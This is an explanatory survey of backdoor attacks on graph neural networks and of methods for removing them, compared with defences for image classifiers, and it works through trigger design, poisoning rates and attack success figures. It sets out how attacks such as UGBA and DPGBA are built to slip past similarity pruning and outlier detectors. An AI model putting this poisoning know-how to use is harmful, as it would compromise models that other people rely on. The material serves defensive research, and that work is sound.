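# Backdoor Unlearning in Graph Neural Networks, Compared with Purifying Image Classifiers

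## Graph neural networks, backdoors and unlearning

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on a graph, which is a set of nodes linked by edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and engineers use them in recommender systems and traffic forecasting. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model. A backdoored GNN labels ordinary inputs correctly, but gives the label the attacker chose when a particular pattern of nodes, edges or features appears. Backdoor unlearning changes the model so that it no longer responds to the pattern but keeps the rest of what it has learned.

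Most backdoor unlearning techniques come from work on image classifiers, and the work on GNNs is recent. In *No Matter What You Do*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) presented GCleaner as the first method for removing a backdoor from a GNN.

### How a GNN computes

Every node in a graph has a list of numbers, called its features. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of graph datasets, describes molecular graphs in which atoms are the nodes, chemical bonds are the edges, and the features include the atomic number. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features describe the words in each paper.

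A GNN works in layers. In each layer every node collects the current representations of its neighbours and uses them to update its own, a step known as message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer k for a node v in two parts:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

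Here N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and h is a node's representation, which starts as its features. AGGREGATE turns the neighbours' representations into one summary, for instance by adding or averaging them. COMBINE merges that summary with the node's own representation. After k layers, a node's representation depends on everything within k steps of it.

The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its layer does both parts at once:

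$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

H holds the representations of all the nodes, one row each. Ã is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, plus a 1 on the diagonal so that each node also counts as its own neighbour. D̃ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of Ã, W holds the weights that training adjusts, and σ is an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node v, the formula divides the representation of each neighbour u, including v itself, by √(d_u d_v), where d is a node's number of neighbours counting itself. It then adds up the results, multiplies the sum by W and applies σ.

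The calculation can be done by hand on a graph of four nodes, where A is connected to B, C and D and there are no other edges. Counting its self-connection, A has d = 4, and each of the others has d = 2. A's own value gets the weight 1/4, the other nodes' own values each get 1/2, and a value passed along an edge gets 1/√8, or about 0.354. Each node has one feature, which is 1 for A, B and C and 5 for D, and W is 1.

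| Node | Weighted sum | New value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 × 1 + 0.354 × (1 + 1 + 5) | 2.72 |
| B | 0.5 × 1 + 0.354 × 1 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.5 × 1 + 0.354 × 1 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.5 × 5 + 0.354 × 1 | 2.85 |

ReLU changes nothing here because every sum is positive. If we delete D and repeat the calculation, A's count falls to 3, the edge weight becomes 1/√6, and A's value is 1.15 instead of 2.72. Attaching D therefore more than doubles A's value, although A's own feature stays the same. A second layer carries the effect to B, which has no edge to D. After two layers, B's value is 1.39 with D in the graph and 0.92 without it.

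Lin, Li and Wang (2024) point out in *MADE* that rewiring a graph's edges can be enough for a successful attack, even when every node feature is clean. In an image, the pixels sit on a fixed grid, so an attacker can only change their values.

### Labels for graphs and labels for nodes

In graph classification, the network gives one label to a whole graph. This requires an extra function, which Xu and colleagues call READOUT, to merge the final representations of all the nodes into one, for example by summing them. AIDS, a standard test set, contains 2,000 molecules with an average of 15.69 atoms each, and the task is to separate the 400 active molecules from the 1,600 inactive ones.

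In node classification, the network labels each node of a single larger graph. Cora, as Kipf and Welling used it, is a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, with 1,433 features per paper and seven classes. Their GCN trained on 140 labelled papers, 20 per class, but had access to the features of every paper. OGB-arxiv (also written ogbn-arxiv) has 169,343 computer science papers and 1,166,243 citations, according to *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025), and the task is to assign each paper to one of 40 subject areas. The citations help with this task. In *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), which introduced the dataset, a GCN reached 71.74% test accuracy, compared with 55.50% for a plain network without access to the citations.

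The difference between the tasks matters when removing poisoned data. Molecules in the AIDS dataset are separate examples, so deleting one leaves the others intact. Deleting a paper from Cora, however, changes the neighbourhood, and therefore the representation, of every paper it was linked to.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally on an input without the trigger (the pattern that activates the backdoor) and gives the attacker's chosen target label on an input with the trigger. Lin and colleagues write these two conditions as f(X, A) = y and f(X ∘ X_tri, A ∘ A_tri) = y_tar, where X is the node features, A the edges, y the natural label, y_tar the target label and ∘ the operation that attaches the trigger. In GCleaner, the first condition is instead that the backdoored model should agree with a clean model, which is more realistic because a clean GCN on Cora already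 mislabels roughly one paper in six.

Attackers usually meet both conditions by attaching the trigger to a small share of the training examples and changing their labels to the target. This share is called the injection rate. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, poisoning 10% of the AIDS dataset was enough for a GCN to give the target label to 100% of the inputs that carried the trigger. Its accuracy on clean molecules was 96.20%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The share can be far smaller on a large graph. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, which introduced the defence RIGBD, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attached triggers of at most three nodes to 565 papers in OGB-arxiv. The strongest of their three attacks then succeeded on 98.82% of triggered test nodes.

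### Measuring the backdoor

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that receive the correct label. The RIGBD experiments set aside 20% of the graph, attach triggers to half of the nodes in it to measure ASR, and measure clean accuracy on the other half.

GCleaner's definition of ASR counts only inputs that the model "misclassified" as the target label. This restriction matters in its AIDS experiments, where the target label is the class with 1,600 members. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would give that label to 80% of all molecules, with or without the trigger, so a fair test has to use molecules from the other class.

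The chance level is a natural baseline for ASR, but only a rough one. With C classes, a model that guesses uniformly at random predicts the target label 1/C of the time, which is 50% for AIDS, 14.29% for Cora and 2.5% for OGB-arxiv. The RIGBD paper removed every trigger from the training data, trained a GCN on the rest, and then attacked it with triggers made to resemble the usual neighbours of the target class. The ASR was still 34.72% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, both more than twice the chance level. A defence that leaves an ASR of 30% on Cora may therefore have removed the entire effect of the poisoning.

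ASR is hard to interpret without clean accuracy. If the attack's target is the larger class in AIDS, a network that labels every molecule as the smaller class has a perfect ASR of 0% but an accuracy of only 20%. A network that labels everything as the larger class has an accuracy of 80% and an ASR of 100%, even if it has no backdoor. The 80% also shows why 1/C is a poor floor for accuracy when the classes differ in size. Networks do collapse in this way. When Lin and colleagues applied an image defence to ENZYMES, a protein dataset with six classes, one network ended with an ASR of 0% and an accuracy of 16.67%, which is 1/C.

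Even together, the two measures don't show whether triggered inputs get their correct labels back. For example, if a triggered paper in Cora belongs to class 3 and the model puts it in class 5, this counts as a success for the defender because 5 is not the target class. The exception is a two-class dataset such as AIDS, where the only label other than the target is the correct one.

### Two meanings of unlearning

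The word "unlearning" covers two different jobs in this literature.

Backdoor unlearning aims to erase the link a model has learned between a trigger and a target label. The defender may have no poisoned examples. GCleaner, for instance, searches the model for a pattern that works like the trigger, then trains the model to stop reacting to it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) study image models in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They treat the history of a backdoored model as three tasks learned in sequence: the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning. They define unlearning as complete when no backdoor effect remains and the model does about as well on the clean task as a clean model would. They argue that this requires an unlearning task that closely resembles the backdoor task and overlaps as little as possible with the clean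 one.

A low ASR does not show that a defence has removed a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned image models that three leading defences had purified, using a few epochs (passes through the data) on a set with a small number of poisoned samples. In most cases the ASR climbed back above 80%, while it stayed low in clean models given the same fine-tuning. The defences had therefore suppressed the backdoor response but left much of what produced it in place.

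The other kind of unlearning starts from a list of training examples and aims to remove their influence from the model. The usual motive is privacy, as when a person withdraws their records, and the usual standard of success is a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data. For graphs, this is called graph unlearning, and the listed items can be nodes, edges or features.

That standard doesn't work for poisoned data because nobody has a full list of the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) define corrective unlearning as undoing the effect of manipulated data after identifying only part of it. They found that most existing methods, including retraining from scratch, fail unless the defender has identified most of the manipulated examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the identified fraction and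 notes that the task gets harder as γ falls.

For example, if 5% of 1,600 AIDS training molecules are poisoned, there are 80 to find. If the defender finds 60, then γ is 0.75, and retraining "without the poison" still uses 20 poisoned molecules among 1,540. The remaining poison can do a lot of harm. In one experiment on OGB-arxiv, RIGBD ran its detector on deliberately weak settings and found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Removing only those triggers and training an ordinary GNN on the rest gave an ASR of around 80%.

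### Two kinds of defender

What a defender can do depends mostly on who trained the model.

Many organisations download a trained model from a platform such as Hugging Face and never see its training data. GCleaner is designed for this situation. The defender has the finished model and a little clean data, but does not know which training graphs carried the trigger or which label is the target. Zhu and colleagues assume much the same for images, and add that the clean set is too small to train a replacement. GCleaner uses 3% of the clean data by default, and 3% of the whole AIDS dataset would be only 60 molecules. The attacker is also strongest in this setting, because whoever supplied the model may have controlled the training as well as the data.

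MADE and RIGBD are designed for a defender who trains their own model on data that someone else has tampered with. The defender has all the poisoned examples but cannot tell which they are, and has no examples known to be clean. Discarding every suspicious example also removes clean ones, which is a greater loss when the dataset is small. Lin and colleagues compare the 2,000 graphs in AIDS and the 600 in ENZYMES with the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and conclude that a graph defender has to identify poisoned examples much more accurately.

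Researchers disagree about whether it is more realistic to defend a model during or after training. Lin and colleagues favour defence during training because they consider collecting extra clean data too much work. The GCleaner paper instead addresses the growing reliance on models trained by third parties, whose original data is unavailable. Each position seems right for the defender it assumes. But the two methods' results are hard to compare, because GCleaner has to repair a model that already contains the backdoor, whereas MADE can act before the backdoor has formed. Their default tests on AIDS also use different injection rates (5% for GCleaner, 10% for MADE).

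## How a backdoor is implanted in a graph

An attacker who can tamper with training data chooses some training examples as victims, builds a trigger, attaches it to the victims, changes their labels to the target label, and waits for someone to train a model on the result. An attacker who supplies the finished model can also adjust its weights directly.

In BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers, the trigger is a small patch of pixels that the attacker adds to some training images. Graphs have no obvious equivalent, because their nodes have no fixed coordinates and one graph can be much larger than another. A graph attacker therefore has to decide what the trigger consists of and which nodes should carry it.

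### Poisoning 80 molecules

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) used a randomly generated subgraph (a few nodes and the edges between them) as the trigger. Their attack has four settings: the number of nodes in the trigger, its density (the share of node pairs that have an edge), the method of generating it, and the injection rate (the share of training graphs the attacker poisons). By default, the trigger has 20% as many nodes as the average graph, its density is 0.8, and the injection rate is 5%.

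In the GCleaner experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the same trigger size and injection rate on AIDS, which gives 80 victims among the 1,600 training molecules. The trigger has 20% of the average 15.69 atoms, which is 3.14, or about three. (The original attack rounds up, which would give four.)

To build the trigger, the attacker takes three unconnected nodes and adds an edge between each pair with probability 0.8. This gives a triangle 51% of the time and a chain of three nodes 38% of the time. The triangle is the better trigger because rings of three atoms are uncommon in molecules, while almost every molecule contains three atoms in a row.

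Next, the attacker picks three atoms at random in each victim, deletes any bonds between them and joins them in the trigger's pattern. The three atoms keep their bonds to the rest of the molecule, and the number of atoms stays the same.

The attacker then gives all 80 victims the target label. The target in the GCleaner experiments is the larger class, so about 64 of 80 victims picked at random already have that label, and relabelling changes only about 16.

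The last step is ordinary training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, write the training objective of a backdoored model as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\ell(f_w(G), y)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\left[\ell(f_w(G'), y_{tar})\right]$$

Here f_w is the model with weights w, G is a clean graph with label y, G′ is a graph with the trigger, and ℓ measures the error of a prediction. An attacker who controls the training can choose λ. A victim who trains on poisoned data averages the loss over all 1,600 molecules, so λ is 80/1,520, or about 0.05. The poisoned molecules have little weight, but the model can fit all of them by learning one pattern.

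Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested how much each part of the attack contributes. They used datasets of Bitcoin transactions, Twitter accounts and scientific collaborations (COLLAB). The table gives the share of test graphs from other classes that received the target label.

| Graphs with the trigger | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
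| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

On Twitter, poisoning the training data raised the trigger's success rate from 24% to 82%, while clean accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. Poisoning had a smaller effect on COLLAB, where the success rate reached 75%. A clean model already gave the target label to 52% of the triggered graphs there, because the target was the largest class and the model tended to choose it when it made a mistake.

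The trigger can vary from graph to graph. When the researchers generated a new random subgraph for every graph in the Twitter dataset, the ASR was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. They suspect that the random subgraphs were similar enough in structure for the model to treat them alike. It matters more that the trigger stands out from the data. Random subgraphs worked better than ones generated to resemble natural networks. When the researchers thinned out the Twitter graphs and used a trigger with a density of 0.3, the ASR dipped where the graphs' density matched the trigger's.

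### How clean atoms come to carry the trigger

Message passing spreads the trigger beyond the three atoms the attacker rewired. Suppose T1, T2 and T3 form the triangle, and T3 still has a bond to a clean atom P. P is also bonded to Q, Q to R, and R to one more atom. To track the trigger, we can give each trigger atom a feature of 1 and each clean atom a feature of 0, then apply the GCN layer from the previous section twice with W = 1. Counting self-connections, T3 has d = 4 and the other named atoms have d = 3.

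| Atom | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 (each) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| T3 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| P | 0 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first layer, P receives 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.29, from T3. In the second, Q receives a third of P's 0.29, although Q has no bond to any trigger atom. R is three steps from the triangle, so the trigger's signal would need a third layer to reach it. If the network sums all the atoms to represent the molecule, P and Q supply about 14% of the trigger's total.

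The spread is usually wider than this because the attacker picks atoms from all over the molecule. In a chain-shaped molecule, each of the three trigger atoms could reach two clean atoms on either side after two layers, for a total of 12 of the roughly 13 clean atoms in an average AIDS molecule. The GCleaner paper warns that this spread can make the representation of the whole graph look malicious.

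This spread makes the backdoor harder to remove from the model. Deleting the trigger atoms from the input would stop their features from spreading, but if a defender only changes how the model treats the final representations of T1, T2 and T3, the traces in P and Q remain. Convolutional image networks also mix neighbouring pixels, but a patch in a fixed corner affects the same positions in every image, whereas the nodes affected by a graph trigger depend on the edges around it.

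### Fitting the trigger to each graph

Random subgraph triggers change only edges. Other triggers change only features, or both features and edges. According to *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025), changing features alone is enough to plant a backdoor for some graph data.

Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) presented the Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA) in *Graph Backdoor*. GTA changes both the graph's structure and its node features, and makes a different trigger for each graph. Their paper and the one on random subgraphs both appeared in June 2020, and each describes its attack as the first backdoor attack on GNNs.

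The original GTA tampers with a model and does not relabel any training data. The attacker takes a pre-trained GNN that turns a graph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and publishes an altered copy. A user adds a classifier and trains the combination for their own task. Because the attacker doesn't know which classifier the user will choose, GTA works on the embeddings. It tries to move triggered graphs close to graphs of the target class, while leaving clean graphs where they were. These two aims become two losses:

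$$\ell_{atk} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\left(f_\theta(m(G; g)),\, f_\theta(G')\right)$$

$$\ell_{ret} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\left(f_\theta(G),\, f_{\theta_0}(G)\right)$$

In the first, G is a graph from outside the target class, m(G; g) is G with the trigger g inserted, and G′ is a graph from the target class. In the second, G is any graph, f_θ is the altered model and f_θ₀ is the original one. Δ is the distance between two embeddings.

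The difficulty is that the best trigger depends on the model, and the attacker is adjusting the model to suit the trigger. Xi and colleagues write this as a two-level optimisation problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \ell_{atk}(\theta^*(g), g) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_{ret}(\theta, g)$$

Optimizing the trigger exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change. GTA instead trains the model for a few steps with the trigger held fixed, then improves the trigger, accounting for how the model will change in its next step. Every 20 rounds or so, it replaces the partly trained model with a fully trained one.

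The printed formula for ℓ_ret doesn't contain the trigger, so the original model already minimises it. For a backdoor to form, the attacker must also train the model on triggered graphs. *HeteroHBA* (2025), an attack on graphs with several types of node, explicitly includes this step in a two-level optimisation. The lower level trains a surrogate, the attacker's stand-in for the victim's model, on the poisoned graph. The upper level then adjusts the trigger generator until the surrogate gives the target label.

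GTA's generator takes a small part of the graph and builds the trigger that will replace it. An attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, first encodes each node i as a vector z_i that reflects its features and surroundings. The generator then puts an edge between nodes i and j if the cosine similarity of W_c z_i and W_c z_j is at least 0.5, where W_c is a learned matrix. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Another learned function turns z_i into the node's new features.

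The attack then searches the graph for a place to insert the trigger, choosing the subgraph with the same number of nodes that needs the fewest edge changes to match it. Because the trigger is itself built from a chosen subgraph, GTA starts with a random subgraph and alternates between updating the trigger and updating the location.

Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two attacks that use one trigger for every graph. In one test, they altered a GNN pre-trained on the AIDS dataset, which was then used to classify toxic molecules. They had access to 1% of the data for the new task. A fully connected trigger with the same features on every node had an attack success rate of 80.2%. Optimising the trigger's edges and the features of each node raised the rate to 85.5%. GTA, which also fits the trigger to each graph, reached 99.8% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

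Later defence papers use the name GTA more loosely. In the GCleaner and RIGBD experiments, GTA's generator produces triggers for poisoned training data, so the attack resembles the poisoning of the 80 molecules, but with a better trigger.

### Choosing the location and the shape

A trigger's location can matter as much as the trigger itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues placed their random subgraph on randomly chosen nodes by default, which gave an ASR of 82% on Twitter. The ASR fell to 68% when they chose the nodes with the most neighbours, 55% for those with the fewest, and 28% for the most densely connected group. The last result is probably so low because replacing a dense group of nodes with a dense trigger changes very little. But on COLLAB, all four placements gave an ASR between 74% and 76%.

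Xu, Xue and Picek proposed in 2021 to choose the trigger's location with GNNExplainer, a tool for finding which parts of a graph a prediction depends on. In the GCleaner paper's description of the attack, the attacker starts with a trained model and runs the tool on each victim graph. GNNExplainer learns a mask of weights between 0 and 1 over the edges and features, adjusting them to make the masked graph's prediction carry as much information as possible about the original prediction. This gives every node an importance score, and the attacker replaces the highest-scoring nodes with the trigger. In the AIDS example, these would be the three atoms that matter most to the classification. Replacing them also removes some of the evidence for the correct label.

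*Motif-Backdoor* (2022) criticises earlier attacks for not explaining how a trigger's structure affects its success. Its attack uses motifs, which are small patterns such as triangles that recur in a set of graphs. The attacker counts the motifs in the data and selects a suitable one as the trigger. They decide where to put it by combining measures of node importance with tests on a surrogate model, including tests that remove nodes. According to the GCleaner paper, *Motif-Backdoor* found that a trigger's frequency in the data can influence how well it works. This fits the earlier finding that a trigger is weaker when it has the same density as the surrounding graph.

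These refinements help more on some datasets than on others. In the GCleaner experiments on Bitcoin, undefended models had ASRs of 79% for random subgraphs, 85% for explanation-based placement, 86% for motifs and 91% for GTA. On AIDS, all four attacks exceeded 95%, so a better trigger could add little.

### Leaving the labels unchanged

If an attacker changes labels, a defender may notice that an example's label doesn't match its content and remove the example before training. Clean-label attacks avoid this risk by adding the trigger only to training examples that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker adds the same trigger to examples from other classes.

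In the AIDS example, a clean-label attacker would choose all 80 victims from the roughly 1,280 training molecules that already have the target label. This makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the model could predict these correct labels from the molecules' ordinary features without learning the trigger. With wrong labels, the trigger is the only simple explanation, so training strongly favors learning it. The GCleaner paper nevertheless reports that clean-label attacks on GNNs have achieved high success rates.

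GCleaner's test on AIDS blurs the distinction between clean-label attacks and attacks that change labels. If the attacker chose the 80 poisoned molecules at random, about 64 already had the target label and were in effect clean-label examples, while only 16 or so received false labels. With the smaller class as the target, about 64 of the 80 labels would be false.

### Attacks on node classification

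In node classification, attackers usually add new nodes to the graph and connect them to the victims. *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) describes the result of adding s nodes to a graph with adjacency matrix A and features X:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & C^T \\ C & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ F \end{bmatrix}$$

B contains the edges between the new nodes, C the edges from the new nodes to existing ones, and F the new nodes' features. For example, an attacker might add a trigger of three fake papers to Cora and link one of them to a real paper. C then has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. The real paper's features don't change, but after message passing its representation also depends on the fake papers.

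*Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024) says the attacker needs a set of training nodes to poison and a generator that produces a trigger for any given node. The number of nodes the attacker can poison and the size of each trigger are both limited.

Xi and colleagues adapted GTA to node classification by replacing a subgraph with a trigger that tries to change the label the GNN predicts for every unlabelled node within K steps, where K is the number of layers in the GNN. Its ASR was 89.7% on a network of Bitcoin transactions and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages. As the trigger grew, the ASR rose and then fell slightly. Xi and colleagues suggest that it fell because the number of nodes within reach grows faster than the trigger's influence on them. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) also found that the benefit of larger triggers levels off, and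 adds that they make the graph look more abnormal.

### Similar triggers and the Prune defence

GTA optimises its triggers for attack success, and in node classification its trigger nodes often had very different features from the nodes they were attached to. This made the triggers noticeable, because many real graphs have homophily, meaning that connected nodes tend to have similar features or labels. In a citation graph, for instance, papers usually cite papers on related subjects.

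The researchers who later developed the attack UGBA used this difference in a defence called Prune. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two nodes at each end of an edge:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|}$$

Prune then deletes edges between nodes with low similarity. Suppose a victim paper has the features (1, 1, 0, 0), where each number records whether a certain word appears. A trigger node with the features (0, 0, 1, 1) has a similarity of 0 to it, so Prune cuts the edge and the trigger can no longer reach the victim. In the RIGBD paper, Zhang and colleagues report that Prune greatly reduced the success of the attacks that existed at the time.

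*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced UGBA to get past this defence. Its generator uses the victim node's features to produce a matching trigger. An additional loss is lower when the trigger resembles the victim and when connected nodes within the trigger resemble each other. UGBA trains the generator against a surrogate GCN in a two-level optimisation like GTA's. It also selects victims deliberately instead of at random, so it can poison fewer nodes.

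A trigger that is similar to its victim can still be distinctive. In the example above, a trigger node with the features (1, 1, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.82 to the victim, so Prune would probably keep the edge. But the trigger contains a third word that the victim doesn't. If the same word appears in every trigger, a model can learn to associate it with the target label.

The trigger's edges are a separate problem because training makes small adjustments, but an edge either exists or doesn't. UGBA rounds each edge to 0 or 1 when it tests the trigger, but uses the unrounded value to calculate the next adjustment.

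### Outlier detection and DPGBA

A trigger can match its victim and still look abnormal in the graph as a whole, because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the feature vectors, not their length. A trigger node with the features (10, 10, 0, 0) has a similarity of exactly 1 to a paper with (1, 1, 0, 0), but it would be an obvious outlier in a dataset of zeros and ones.

Outlier detection looks for such nodes without comparing them with their neighbours. The defender trains a graph auto-encoder, a network that compresses the information about each node and then reconstructs it. Because most of the graph is clean, the auto-encoder learns to reconstruct ordinary nodes well. The defender then removes the nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. According to the RIGBD paper, the triggers of both GTA and UGBA are outliers by this measure, even though UGBA's resemble their victims.

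In response to this finding, the same researchers designed DPGBA, an attack that trains its trigger generator against an outlier detector. The detector learns to tell triggers from ordinary nodes, while the generator learns to produce triggers that the detector can't pick out. The generator also has to keep the attack effective, since an ordinary node would be useless as a trigger. One way to do both is to imitate the usual neighbours of nodes in the target class, and such triggers sometimes work even on a model trained without poisoned data.

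## Image defences applied unchanged to graphs

Fine-tuning and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) are two common ways to repair a backdoored image classifier. Both need only the trained model and some clean data, and the defender doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like. Neither method depends on pixels, so a defender can run them unchanged on a GNN. They have worked much worse on graphs than on images, though it is less certain why.

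### Fine-tuning on images

Fine-tuning continues training all the model's weights on clean examples for a few epochs. These examples don't contain the trigger, so training no longer reinforces the model's response to it, and changes to shared weights can gradually erase that response. But the neurons behind a backdoor tend to be inactive on clean inputs. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the gradient for its weights is also zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change them.

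In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) measured how well fine-tuning removes backdoors when there is little clean data. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 90% of CIFAR-10's training images, and kept the rest for the defence. Fine-tuning on 500 clean images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 99.97% to 11.70%. The ASR of Blend, which mixes random noise into the whole image, fell only from 100% to 47.17%.

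Doubling the learning rate, which makes each adjustment larger, reduced these figures to 2.95% and 10.20%. It also increased the average drop in clean accuracy across six attacks from 3.5 to 7.0 percentage points.

### Adversarial neuron pruning on images

ANP deletes neurons instead of retraining weights. It relies on an observation by Wu and Wang, who changed each neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, choosing the changes that caused the most errors. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones and mostly misclassified images as the target label, even though no image carried a trigger.

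Changing a neuron's weights and bias can greatly increase its output on clean images if that output was close to zero. Suppose a backdoor neuron has a weighted input of 2.0 on a clean image and a bias of −1.9, so its output is 0.1. Raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 2.8 − 1.14 = 1.66, more than 16 times the original output. The same changes to a neuron with a weighted input of 2.0 and a bias of −0.1 raise its output from 1.9 to 2.74, an increase of about 44%.

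To find the sensitive neurons, ANP multiplies each neuron's weights by a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves:

$$\min_{m}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\right]$$

𝓛 is the loss on clean data, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's parameters by that neuron's mask value. δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and biases, and the perturbation budget ε limits their size. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst changes within the budget, which favours small mask values on neurons that greatly reduce accuracy when perturbed. α sets the balance between the two terms.

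All the masks start at 1. For each batch of clean images, the algorithm picks random changes within the budget, takes one gradient step to increase the loss, then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, the defender deletes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 by setting its weights to zero. The other neurons keep their original weights. The method can work with little data because the defender has to judge only 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, rather than retrain 11 million weights.

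The table gives the ASR after each defence, with fine-tuning at the lower learning rate.

| Clean images | Fine-tuning, BadNets | Fine-tuning, Blend | ANP, BadNets | ANP, Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.60% | 0.86% | 3.34% | 2.13% |
| 500 | 11.70% | 47.17% | 0.45% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 82.58% | 100.00% | 0.45% | 5.70% |

With 50 images, fine-tuning fails but ANP still removes most of the backdoor. The two ANP entries of 0.45% also have identical standard deviations, so one may be a copying error. ANP lowers accuracy from about 94% to between 86% and 90% with 50 images, compared with an average loss of 1.5 points across the six attacks with 500 images.

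More recent image defences also reach a low attack success rate. *SemPurify* (2026), which cleans the input images without changing the model, reports an average of 1.19% on CIFAR-10.

### The same defences on graphs

Lin and colleagues used fine-tuning and ANP as baselines for MADE. They attacked graph classification with GTA and node classification with UGBA, both at an injection rate of 10%. Each table cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, in per cent. Both are averages over a GCN, a graph attention network (GAT) and GraphSAGE, which combines information from a sample of neighbours.

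| Dataset | No defence | Fine-tuning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graph classification* | | | |
| AIDS | 99.9 / 96.4 | 90.4 / 94.6 | 99.6 / 96.5 |
| PROTEINS | 100 / 68.4 | 91.5 / 73.2 | 100 / 70.6 |
| PROTEINS_full | 98.3 / 71.6 | 81.2 / 59.8 | 99.4 / 73.6 |
| ENZYMES | 100 / 35.6 | 32.1 / 28.5 | 98.3 / 42.4 |
| *Node classification* | | | |
| Cora | 90.3 / 80.4 | 77.0 / 81.8 | 52.3 / 79.0 |
| PubMed | 82.6 / 81.7 | 68.8 / 78.7 | 76.3 / 81.3 |
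| OGB-arxiv | 64.8 / 62.1 | 50.5 / 49.3 | 47.1 / 66.8 |
| Flickr | 85.3 / 44.0 | 37.5 / 28.8 | 27.2 / 48.7 |

ANP had almost no effect on the backdoors in graph classification. It did better in node classification, where the ASR fell to between 27% and 76%, although the drop was only six points on PubMed (a citation network of diabetes papers).

On OGB-arxiv, the undefended GAT had an ASR of 0.01%, so it had not learned the backdoor, yet the GAT's ASR after ANP was 48.41%. Deleting neurons is unlikely to create a backdoor, so the two figures probably come from separately trained models. For the GCN and GraphSAGE alone, the average ASR fell from 97% to 46%, a much larger improvement than the OGB-arxiv average in the table shows.

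Zhang and colleagues ran a second test of fine-tuning on graphs in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, the paper that introduced the defence GraphNAD. They varied the amount of clean data on the PROTEINS dataset. They used the backdoor attack GTA, and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 93.88% before fine-tuning. Their third network was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the representations of a node's neighbours.

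| Clean data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.37% | 85.98% | 42.45% |
| 10% | 79.72% | 63.34% | 35.82% |
| 15% | 72.09% | 58.38% | 27.34% |
| 20% | 63.42% | 38.93% | 22.86% |

According to the paper's abstract, 20% clean data brings the ASR below 25%, but only the GIN's ASR fell that far. Twenty per cent is also a lot of clean data. If it refers to the whole dataset, as the percentages in the paper's later tests do, it is about 223 proteins, as many as in the entire test set.

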